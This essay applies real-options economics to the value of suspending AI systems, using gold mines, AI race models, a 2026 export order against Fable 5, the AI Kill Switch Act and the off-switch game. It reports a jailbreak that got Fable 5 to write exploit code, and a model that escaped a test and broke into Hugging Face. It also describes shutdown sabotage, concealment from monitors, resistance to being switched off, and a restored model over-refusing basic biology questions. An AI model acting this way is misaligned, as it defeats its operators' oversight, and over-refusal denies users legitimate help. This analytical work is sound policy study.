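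A company could apply these tests to a shutdown provision without estimating a probability. It would ask whether its contracts permit a suspension, whether its customers have an alternative, and whether a worried engineer can reach the person who decides. But Tran finds that the published national indicators largely fail to measure feasible exit, so we can't yet use the concept to tell which country or company has kept more of its options. Trigeorgis and Reuer also warn that a firm that tries many small things may say it takes an "options approach" without holding a clear right to do anything later.

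For governments, the Institute for Law & AI has proposed a strategy called radical optionality. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they might need later. They rest the case on four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
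- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will pose or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably require some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so governments can't wait until it arrives.

The fourth assumption is effectively an option argument, because a government that hasn't prepared won't be able to choose when the time comes. Bullock (2026), in AI Frontiers, gives examples of such preparation: protection for whistleblowers, reporting requirements, reforms to how governments hire and contract AI experts, stronger security at AI companies and a network of organizations that can test models. He argues that these measures improve safety without significantly hindering innovation.

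If that is right, governments don't need to price the option, because one that costs almost nothing is worth having as long as it might be useful. The argument is weaker for measures that do cost something, such as spare computing capacity held for emergencies or a rule that every hospital must keep a second system. For these, a government has to compare the cost with the benefit, and it can't work out how much to spend from the advice to "preserve optionality".

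Bullock expects criticism from both sides. People who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will find the strategy too weak. Libertarians may feel that it gives the government new powers and trusts it not to invent reasons to use them. He concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse these powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to regulate. One reader of the article welcomed the separation between building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it, but called that decision the harder problem.

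But the value of the capacity depends on that decision. An option used at the wrong time can leave its holder with a net loss after counting what they paid for it. Governments could fill the gap without pricing anything by following Adner and Levinthal's advice and writing down in advance what evidence would lead them to act, such as a breach of a risk ceiling. Agreeing on a ceiling would be difficult, but probably easier before an emergency than during one.

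## Whether the operator would use the switch

In the worked example, the right to suspend the service is worth 31.25 because the operator uses it as soon as the bad quarter begins. If the operator hesitates for a quarter, the right is worth 10, and if it never acts, the right is worth nothing. An analyst who assigned these outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent would value the switch at about 18.6, although it would cost just as much to build and maintain. Nobody has collected data on these probabilities for AI companies, but economists have studied how gold mine owners use the same kind of option.

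### What gold-mine owners did

Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They recorded when each mine was open or closed and searched news reports and company filings for the reasons. Of the 285 mines, 213 closed at least once. The owners of 86 blamed low gold prices, 79 mines ran out of ore, and the owners of 44 gave no reason. Only 26 mines reopened, and the owners of ten of those cited higher gold prices.

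Moel and Tufano tested Brennan and Schwartz's theory with a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It estimates the probability that a mine is open in a given year from the gold price, its volatility, the mine's costs and whether the mine was open the year before. The table shows how that probability changes when one condition changes and the others stay at their averages. Except for the gold price, "higher" means one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation.

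| Conditions | Chance of being open, if open last year | Chance of being open, if closed last year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 an ounce higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| Higher variable costs | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Higher fixed costs | 97.5% | 34.0% |
| More volatile gold price | 94.0% | No clear effect |

These results mostly agree with the theory. Owners were more likely to keep a mine open when gold was expensive and the mine was cheap to run. Higher fixed costs made closing less likely, which fits the theory because Moel and Tufano used them as a rough measure of what a closed mine costs to maintain. The large difference between the two columns is hysteresis. Gold fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 between 1988 and 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. When the price recovered, few of the closed mines reopened.

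The owners in the sample were slower to close when the price was more volatile. The effect is small and only weakly significant, but it is some evidence that they valued the chance of a recovery, since a manager who simply recalculated net present value each year would ignore volatility.

Moel and Tufano also fitted the model to the years up to 1996 and used it to predict 1997. Its predictions were correct for 91 percent of the mines. Guessing that every mine would stay as it was would have been correct for 72 percent, though they could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. The model did clearly better than that guess on the mines that opened or closed that year, predicting 78 percent of the changes.

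The study lacks supporting evidence where the theory most needs it. In theory, switching costs cause hysteresis, but Moel and Tufano's two measures of these costs, the type of mine and the cost of building it, had no detectable effect. With so few reopenings, they also found little sign that the gold price influenced when closed mines reopened.

A more basic limit is that the study's data showed whether a mine was open but not the price at which its owner should have closed it. An owner who always closed too late would still close more often when prices fell, and in the data would look like an owner with high closing costs. The study therefore supports the view that managers respond to the right conditions in the right direction, but not that they act at the right time.

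Bad timing may not matter much for a mine. In the case from Dixit with a restart cost of 4, the best policy is to stop when revenue falls to about 77 percent of running costs, and the switch is then worth 7.7. The same equations give a value of 7.3 if the owner waits until revenue falls to 65 percent of running costs, 6.0 at 50 percent, and 3.3 at 30 percent. Stopping late reduces the value slowly because a mine can't lose more than its running costs. An AI system has no such limit, so its operator would have to time decisions much better than a mine owner to get the same share of the calculated price.

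### Why a losing operation stays open

Moel and Tufano found that whether a mine stayed open depended partly on the rest of the company, whereas in Brennan and Schwartz's theory only the mine's own economics matter. By one of their estimates, a mine that was open last year had a 65 percent chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, and a 37 percent chance if it was the owner's only one. Owners were also more likely to keep a mine open when their other mines had low costs. These effects weakened when Moel and Tufano allowed for lasting differences between companies.

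One established explanation, from the economist Michael Jensen, is that diversified companies are slow to leave failing businesses because profits elsewhere can cover the losses. Closing a mine means laying people off, and a manager who is reluctant to do that can delay longer when the company has other profits than when the mine is its only business.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Shared processing plants could also make mines open and close together, but they are probably not the reason, because the costs of distant mines had about the same effect as those of nearby ones. On the other hand, companies were less likely to keep their small mines open than their large ones, even though a small mine should be the easiest to hide. Two other plausible causes of delay had no measurable effect: having several owners, who would have to agree on a closure, and being in the same state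 or country as the company's headquarters.

If Jensen's explanation is right, it applies even more strongly to AI. A mine's losses at least appear in its owner's accounts, whereas harm that an AI system does to outsiders may not appear in the operator's. A company with several models can offer its customers a fallback, which makes suspending one cheaper but doesn't guarantee that the company will do so early. Companies with several mines can likewise move managers to another site when they close one, yet they still kept their mines open longer.

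Psychologists describe another cause of delay, escalation of commitment, in which people who chose a project invest more in it after bad news rather than admit they chose wrongly. An AI company could reduce both problems by giving the power to suspend a model to someone who neither approved its launch nor is responsible for its revenue.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

An AI company that shuts down its system may permanently lose customers to a rival, whereas a gold mine that closes for a year can sell its gold later at the world price. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that such competition can make companies ignore even an enormous danger. The paper models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work that humans can.

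The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and creates a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other. In an invented example, the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 0.6, the cost is 20, and the follower gets nothing.

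| | Catastrophe costs each player 50 | Catastrophe costs each player 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 20 | −160 |
| Follower's payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 40 | 40 |
| Each player's payoff if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Leading is better than following by 40 in both columns. When the catastrophe costs 500, the leader expects to lose 160, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 200 if the other player deploys first. Both would be better off if neither deployed.

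A player prefers leading to following once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], which is about 33 here. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is 67 if D is 50 and 367 if D is 500. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A larger catastrophe raises only the second threshold, which widens the region.

The same reasoning applies to suspension. Suppose two companies serve similar systems, each earns 40 by continuing, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not one of them stops. A company that suspends its system gives up 40 and still faces the same danger, so it will never use its switch, however large D is, and the switch is worth nothing to it.

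This conclusion depends on the assumption that stopping one's own system leaves the danger unchanged. Tan states this assumption explicitly and contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can preserve the peace. The assumption is most plausible when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system or when customers would take the same dangerous requests elsewhere, and least plausible when the danger comes from a fault found only in one company's model.

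Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which fits a race for lasting dominance better than an ordinary software market. Fable 5, for example, could return to the market after its suspension. Tan presents the work as real options theory but derives the two thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. The thresholds don't account for volatility, or for the value of waiting to learn more, which Tan leaves for later research.

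### When stopping does reduce the danger

Let r be the amount by which a company lowers the probability of catastrophe when it suspends its own system. Suspending saves the company rD and costs it 40, so it should suspend when rD is greater than 40. If D is 500, any reduction above 8 percentage points is enough. If D is 50, the reduction would have to exceed 80 points, which is impossible when the total risk is 40 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision again once suspending the system lowers the probability of catastrophe.

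How much a company lowers the risk by using its switch depends partly on how many other companies are running similar systems. Suppose the total risk is still 40 percent, stopping costs each company 40, and each company's system contributes an equal and independent chance of causing the catastrophe. With two companies, either one can lower the risk by about 17 points if it stops. At a D of 500, that reduction is worth 87 to the company, so it stops. With ten companies, one can lower the risk by only about 3 points, which is worth 16, so it keeps running. Yet if all ten stopped, each would avoid an expected loss of 200 at a cost of 40. The benefit of stopping alone would be smaller still if customers of the suspended system moved to the others.

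Tan considers a related case, in which the risk depends on who deploys. If a company believes its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, then, with no prize for the follower, leading is better than following by

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

A company that trusts its own system more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If D is 500, and the company's system is safe with probability 0.6 and the rival's with probability 0.5, the premium is 50 and the advantage of leading rises from 40 to 90. But if the rival's system is safe with probability 0.7, the premium becomes −50 and the company should let the rival go first. A company that thinks its own system is the more dangerous one thus has a selfish reason to hold back, but each company may sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

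The formula also explains why Tan doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would end the race. An accident might persuade everyone that D is larger than they had thought. A larger D changes nothing if D cancels out, and it makes each company keener to stay ahead if each considers itself safer than its rivals. But an accident that reveals a fault in one company's system raises that company's r, and with it the chance that the company will use its switch to suspend the system.

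### Liability, prize-sharing and a voluntary fee

One of Tan's remedies is a penalty that only the leader pays, so it doesn't cancel when the payoffs of leading and following are compared. In the example, if the leader pays a penalty of P when its system proves unsafe, the advantage of leading falls to 40 − 0.4P, which is negative once P exceeds 100. Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2D to make companies wait as long as society would want, whatever the size of the prize. It has to equal both players' losses combined because the leader's own loss doesn't influence its choice to lead.

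After a true catastrophe, there might be nobody left to collect the penalty. Tan therefore proposes that the company put up the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if the system is deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the formula, however, the company pays only if the system proves unsafe. A penalty that is certain needs to be only 2(1 − π)D, or 400 instead of 1,000 when D is 500. Tan concedes that the company could not pay either sum if D represented the end of civilization. He thinks the rule is most useful for severe but survivable disasters, and notes that even a partial penalty helps.

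A certificate at launch would do little to encourage suspension, because the operator decides whether to suspend the system after launch, when it learns something new. To encourage the operator to use its switch, the penalty would have to apply to running the system after a serious warning. The operator in the worked example ignores its suspension switch if it pays for less than about 58 percent of the harm, so such a penalty could lead it to use the switch.

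Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, the winner of the race promises in advance to give part of its gains to others. If the follower got a third of the prize in the example, leading and following would be equally attractive, and with a larger share each company would rather let the other take the risk. To match society's preferred threshold whatever the size of the prize, the share would have to be a third when D is 50 and about 48 percent when D is 500. The equivalent for suspension would be an arrangement that limits what a company loses by stopping, such as insurance for lost revenue or an agreement that rivals will serve its customers and then hand them back.

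Tan also considers letting each side verify how far the other has got. A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be careful without much risk of losing its lead. But a rival that learns it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

All of these remedies need an authority that can force companies or countries to comply, and no such authority exists worldwide. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to work without one. An independent matchmaker would help AI laboratories find useful ways to share computing power, data and discoveries, and charge them a fee for each deal. The laboratories would join voluntarily because finding a partner and negotiating alone would cost more. The fee would equal the expected harm from the speedup the deal causes, and the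 matchmaker would spend it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

The plan depends on research that improves safety without making AI more capable. Kapelko proves, in a simplified version of the model, that if too much of the money speeds up the race, no number of deals can make up for it. Even in the favorable case, when there is little safety research to begin with, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed to close the suicide region by less than a third.

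The proposal also would not make a company more willing to stop. Safety research raises π, which makes leading more attractive. If π rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example with a D of 500, the leader's payoff would improve from −160 to 20, but its advantage over the follower would grow from 40 to 70. Kapelko's mechanism could therefore make a race less dangerous while giving each company more reason to compete. Of the proposals here, only the penalty and the shared prize would make an operator more likely to use its switch.

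### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a decision that seems to contradict Tan's pessimism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and gives Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

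ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The delay and the reassignments are costly, and no law required Anthropic to make them.

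Amodei's explanation is that caution brings rewards that Tan's payoffs leave out. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts employees, and sometimes customers, until its competitors copy it. Fortune (2026) observed in September that two leading companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If caution wins customers, stopping costs less than the 40 in the example. But the reward is for visible caution, which a company can show with a modest delay.

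Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. But the company had been publicly traded for only eleven days, and a single day's rise could have many causes. Moel and Tufano looked at 27 mine closures with exact dates and found that the owners' shares fell by an average of 0.6 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post questioned how much Anthropic had given up. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival.

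Whatever its motives, Anthropic used an option to wait, which is cheaper to use than an option to suspend. The delayed model had no customers, and Anthropic's existing products stayed available, as Rojas notes. The company therefore kept its current revenue, broke no contracts and will have no service to restart. Suspending a deployed model would mean losing revenue, breaking contracts and having a service to restart. Anthropic also chose when to decide, without the pressure of an accident or the poor evidence that usually comes with one.

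A restraint on new AI models can be mild if older ones keep working. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

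Amodei distinguishes slowing down from stopping. He considers a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the field together. They write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Tan's model predicts the same pressure, and Anthropic's six weeks suggest that it is strong but not absolute.

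Evidence about deployed products is thinner. Companies withdrew Tay and Galactica early, and a government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, so in none of these cases did a company choose to suspend a profitable model that many customers depended on. An analyst could reasonably use the November delay to raise the estimated chance that Anthropic would hold back an unreleased model, but should change the estimate for suspending a deployed one much less. Better evidence would come from smaller decisions, such as whether a company throttles a popular model when its own written criteria require it, and how long it takes.

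## When a government or a customer can also order a shutdown

An operator with sole control of its switch suspends a system only when the losses it avoids, V, exceed what it gives up, I. If someone else can order the suspension, the operator gets V − I even when that is negative. It has in effect given away an option on its own service. Investors who buy a callable bond give the borrower a similar option, to repay early when it suits the borrower, and in return they pay less than they would for the same bond without it. An AI company gets no discount or payment for the option it gives. But an order can also stop a system that does more harm to outsiders than it earns, which the operator might never stop voluntarily.

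### The order of June 12, 2026

The US Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

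The White House adviser David Sacks blamed Anthropic, saying it "refused to fix" the flaw, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Outsiders had little information for judging this, because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted soon afterward.

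The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, but never so broadly. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

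Anthropic disabled both models within hours. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Customers got no notice, whereas Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. The State of AI, a news site, reported that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model.

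The restart depended on negotiation. On June 26 the department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the controls on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models in a second letter on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to agree on release procedures for current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

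Anthropic also offered the government early access to important new models, staff to work beside its testers and computing power for its research. In the two-mode model, these promises belong partly to K, the cost of restarting, but most of them continue after the restart and so also add a standing cost. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also describes customers' complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work.

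There seems to be no public figure for the revenue Anthropic lost. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, puts the company's total revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. Losing 1% of revenue for nineteen days would therefore have cost about $17 million. The share lost was probably small because the model was so new.

The damage to expectations may have been larger. FutureSearch had forecast Anthropic's value 90 days after its stock market listing. Its middle estimate did not fall after the order, but its pessimistic estimate, with a 10 percent chance of a lower value, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion. That estimate recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. These are one forecaster's judgments. FutureSearch expected some of the damage to remain because investors had learned that the government could switch off the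 company's best product. Anthropic likewise warned in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the June order, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917, July 23, 2026), a bill written for such orders. It has not become law. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) gives two events as reasons for the bill. One is the June order, for which the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". In the other, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

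The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill seems to exclude developers that only publish weights, which makes sense because they have no switch to maintain. It is less clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately. If it does, a model released this year has no revenue from last year, so the bill would not have covered Fable 5 three days after its release.

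Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's office also lists throttling as a requirement, but the bill only requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider mandating it, along with disabling a capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Leaving throttling optional is strange, because a targeted throttle was worth more than suspension in the worked example. However, the power to suspend a pattern of use comes close to a targeted throttle.

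The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
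- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so it might not qualify. The Secretary could argue that the test ended once the model began attacking a real company, and the bill does define red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

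The June case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers got the model to do what they asked, nobody reported any harm, and their work may have been structured testing. The bill therefore might not have authorized an order in either case its sponsors cite.

Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, tell users, and preserve the model's weights. Preserving the weights would make even a full shutdown a suspension in option terms. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, after which an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

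The bill's process is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June, and close to the statutory process the company said it wanted. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. A company planning for an order could estimate the cost of suspending much better than the cost of restarting.

### A fine of $20 million a day

A company that disobeyed an emergency order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. The maximum fine is therefore about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue and roughly equal to its adjusted daily operating profit.

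Those figures cover all of Anthropic's models. A company that suspends one model still pays for most of its chips and staff, so its loss is nearly all the revenue that customers don't move to its other models. If that loss is under $20 million a day, the fine alone is reason enough to obey. A flagship model could easily bring in more, so the fine is weakest against the companies with the most widely used systems. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, and the same fine would be about fifteen times its daily revenue.

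Failing to maintain the switch would bring fines of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That is probably more than it costs to maintain one, so this part of the bill looks easier to enforce through fines.

Companies would have other reasons to obey an order. The Attorney General could take the matter to a federal court, and defying a court's order is far more serious than owing a fine. The Secretary would also check compliance through audits and inspections. If the system caused a disaster after a formal warning, the company would struggle to defend itself against lawsuits, perhaps without enough insurance. *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

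### Who decides, what stops and when

Legal writers have objected both to the power itself and to how the government used it in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare, an online legal publication, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for using it. Klaassen and Frazier, writing in Lawfare in October, called lawmakers' plans "dangerously unclear" on who decides, what stops and when.

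The Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But it doesn't change export control law, so the Commerce Department could still send another private letter, and a company would have to prepare for two authorities with different standards.

It is less clear what an order would shut off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so an order could apply to one product or to both. The bill also covers software that uses AI to work autonomously, and companies that build someone else's model into their own systems. An order might therefore stop a model, a product built on it, or one company's use of it, and the costs of these would be very different.

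The standard for when to act excludes a dangerous weakness that nobody has yet exploited, but a coding agent that changes a safety setting without permission might count as a loss of control even if it does no damage. The requirement of proportionality would then be the main limit on the government's response, and officials may find it hard to show restraint after a frightening event. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

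### What an outside order is worth

The three-quarter example can show how much mistaken suspensions matter. As before, the figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Suppose an authority orders a suspension at the start of every bad state and lifts it a quarter later if the system is repaired. It also mistakenly orders one in a share e of good states. Each mistake costs 100, as a false alarm did, and good states have a probability of 0.75, so mistakes cost 75e on average.

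The benefit depends on what the operator would have done anyway:

| What the operator does in a bad state | Gain from correct orders | Share of good states in which mistakes cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always suspends at once | 0 | 0% |
| Suspends at once half the time, a quarter late 30% of the time, never 20% of the time | 12.6 | 17% |
| Never suspends | 31.25 | 42% |

An outside authority's power to order a shutdown is most useful when the operator would not shut the system down itself, and can only add mistakes when the operator already acts promptly. A regulator might therefore do better to act only when a company has failed to follow its own written criteria for stopping.

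Slow restarts also reduce the benefit. If the authority never lifts an order during the three quarters, correct orders against an operator that never suspends are worth 23.75 instead of 31.25, and each mistake costs 160 instead of 100. The gain then disappears once the authority makes mistakes in about 20 percent of good states, less than half the earlier limit. A deadline for reviewing each order would therefore be worth adding to the Act.

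An authority could also order a suspension for reasons unrelated to danger, which would count as a mistake here. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, questions whether the June order was neutral, because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in August a district court ruled that the government's actions were retaliation, but that in September a divided appeals court panel upheld the label. This dispute gives companies a reason to assume a higher e than officials would, though it doesn't establish the motive for the June order.

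### What the risk of an order does to investment

If an operator pays for half the harm, it never suspends the system by choice. The deployment is worth 213.1 to it when nobody can order a stop. Correct orders lower that by 6.25 because they end a service that was still profitable for the operator. Mistaken orders in 10 percent of good states lower it by another 8.6, to about 198. At a development cost of 200, the operator would build the system if all orders were correct, but not if mistaken orders were this frequent.

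David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that the order would have a "chilling effect". He thought OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of losing billions to a similar order, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

Less investment does not always hurt society, though. If we count all the harm but leave out what customers gain beyond the price, the deployment in this example is worth 126.25 without outside orders and 150 with them. At a development cost of 200, it is not worth building in either case. At a cost of 140, the company builds it either way, and the orders turn a loss for society into a gain.

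Mistaken shutdown orders hurt careful companies. A deployment is worth 157.5 to an operator that pays for all the harm and always suspends promptly. Mistaken orders in 10 percent of good states lower that to 150, so a system that cost 155 to develop would no longer be worth building, and society would lose a useful product.

The Act's supporters expect the opposite effect on investment. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, compares the switch to brakes, which let cars go faster, and predicts that companies able to stop their systems will win customers in riskier markets. That is plausible for the ability to stop a system but less so for the government's power to order a stop, which a customer may see as one more way to lose the service. *Fable's Return and Fallout* expresses doubt that governments should intervene but argues that a predictable process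 would at least encourage investment. Published standards do lower the cost, because a company can avoid some orders by meeting them.

Outside orders also change how much a company will spend on the switch. The operator that pays for half the harm expects to lose 14.9 from orders. If the government could only give orders to companies that had built a switch, this operator would rather not build one, which is a good argument for making the switch compulsory. In June, however, Anthropic's inability to check nationality did not protect it and made the suspension wider. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI developers and their customers should now consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

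Finer controls are worth more to a company that expects blunt orders. A mistaken suspension costs the operator in the example 115. If the authority accepted the targeted throttle instead, the mistake would cost 51.5. If mistakes occur in 10 percent of good states, that saving alone would justify spending up to about 4.8 on the throttle. The power to order a shutdown can therefore reduce investment in AI systems while increasing investment in more precise controls.

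### Stop rights in contracts

A customer can stop using a system, within the terms of its contract. The US government did this in February 2026, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cost it material revenue, but other customers kept their service, unlike in June.

A contract can give a customer more than this, such as the right to have the provider halt any AI agent working in the customer's systems. Products like MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which Axios describes, already work at the level of a single agent or account. If the service in the worked example had a hundred equal customers, one customer mistakenly suspending its own service would cost about 1, compared with 100 for a mistaken order covering everyone. A customer may also notice some problems first, as when a hospital finds errors in its own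 patients' records long before the provider does. But customers will stop a system mainly for harm to themselves, and a customer who is using it to commit crimes won't stop it at all. A right to suspend the whole service would be harder to justify, because one customer could then impose the cost on the other ninety-nine.

Customers may also want a promise that the provider will not suspend the system. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. If these included compensation for interruptions, they would raise the cost of suspending the system. In the worked example, an operator that pays for three-quarters of the harm suspends the service in a bad state, and its switch is worth 12.5. If its contracts made it pay customers more than 50 for a suspension, which is half of what the service brings in each quarter,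 it would keep the harmful system running and the switch would be worth nothing to it. Exempting safety suspensions from the compensation, or promising customers a fallback model instead of money, would preserve the switch's value.

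## Whether an AI system would accept being switched off

In the calculations so far, an AI system, like a mine, stops once someone with the authority decides to stop it. But an AI agent can't finish its task while it is off, and if that leads it to interfere with the switch, the option to switch it off is worth less.

People were arguing about whether a machine would accept being switched off long before AI agents existed. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, because it would usually achieve more by staying on. Others reply that a machine would resist only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Neither side needs to assume the machine has feelings, because in this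 debate a system "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) replaced these informal arguments with a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields zero. It can also tell the person its plan and wait for them to either allow the action or switch it off.

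Suppose first that the person knows U and never makes a mistake. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching itself off by looking only at the average value of U, so it can expect no more than max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over the values the robot considers possible. Waiting is always at least as good:

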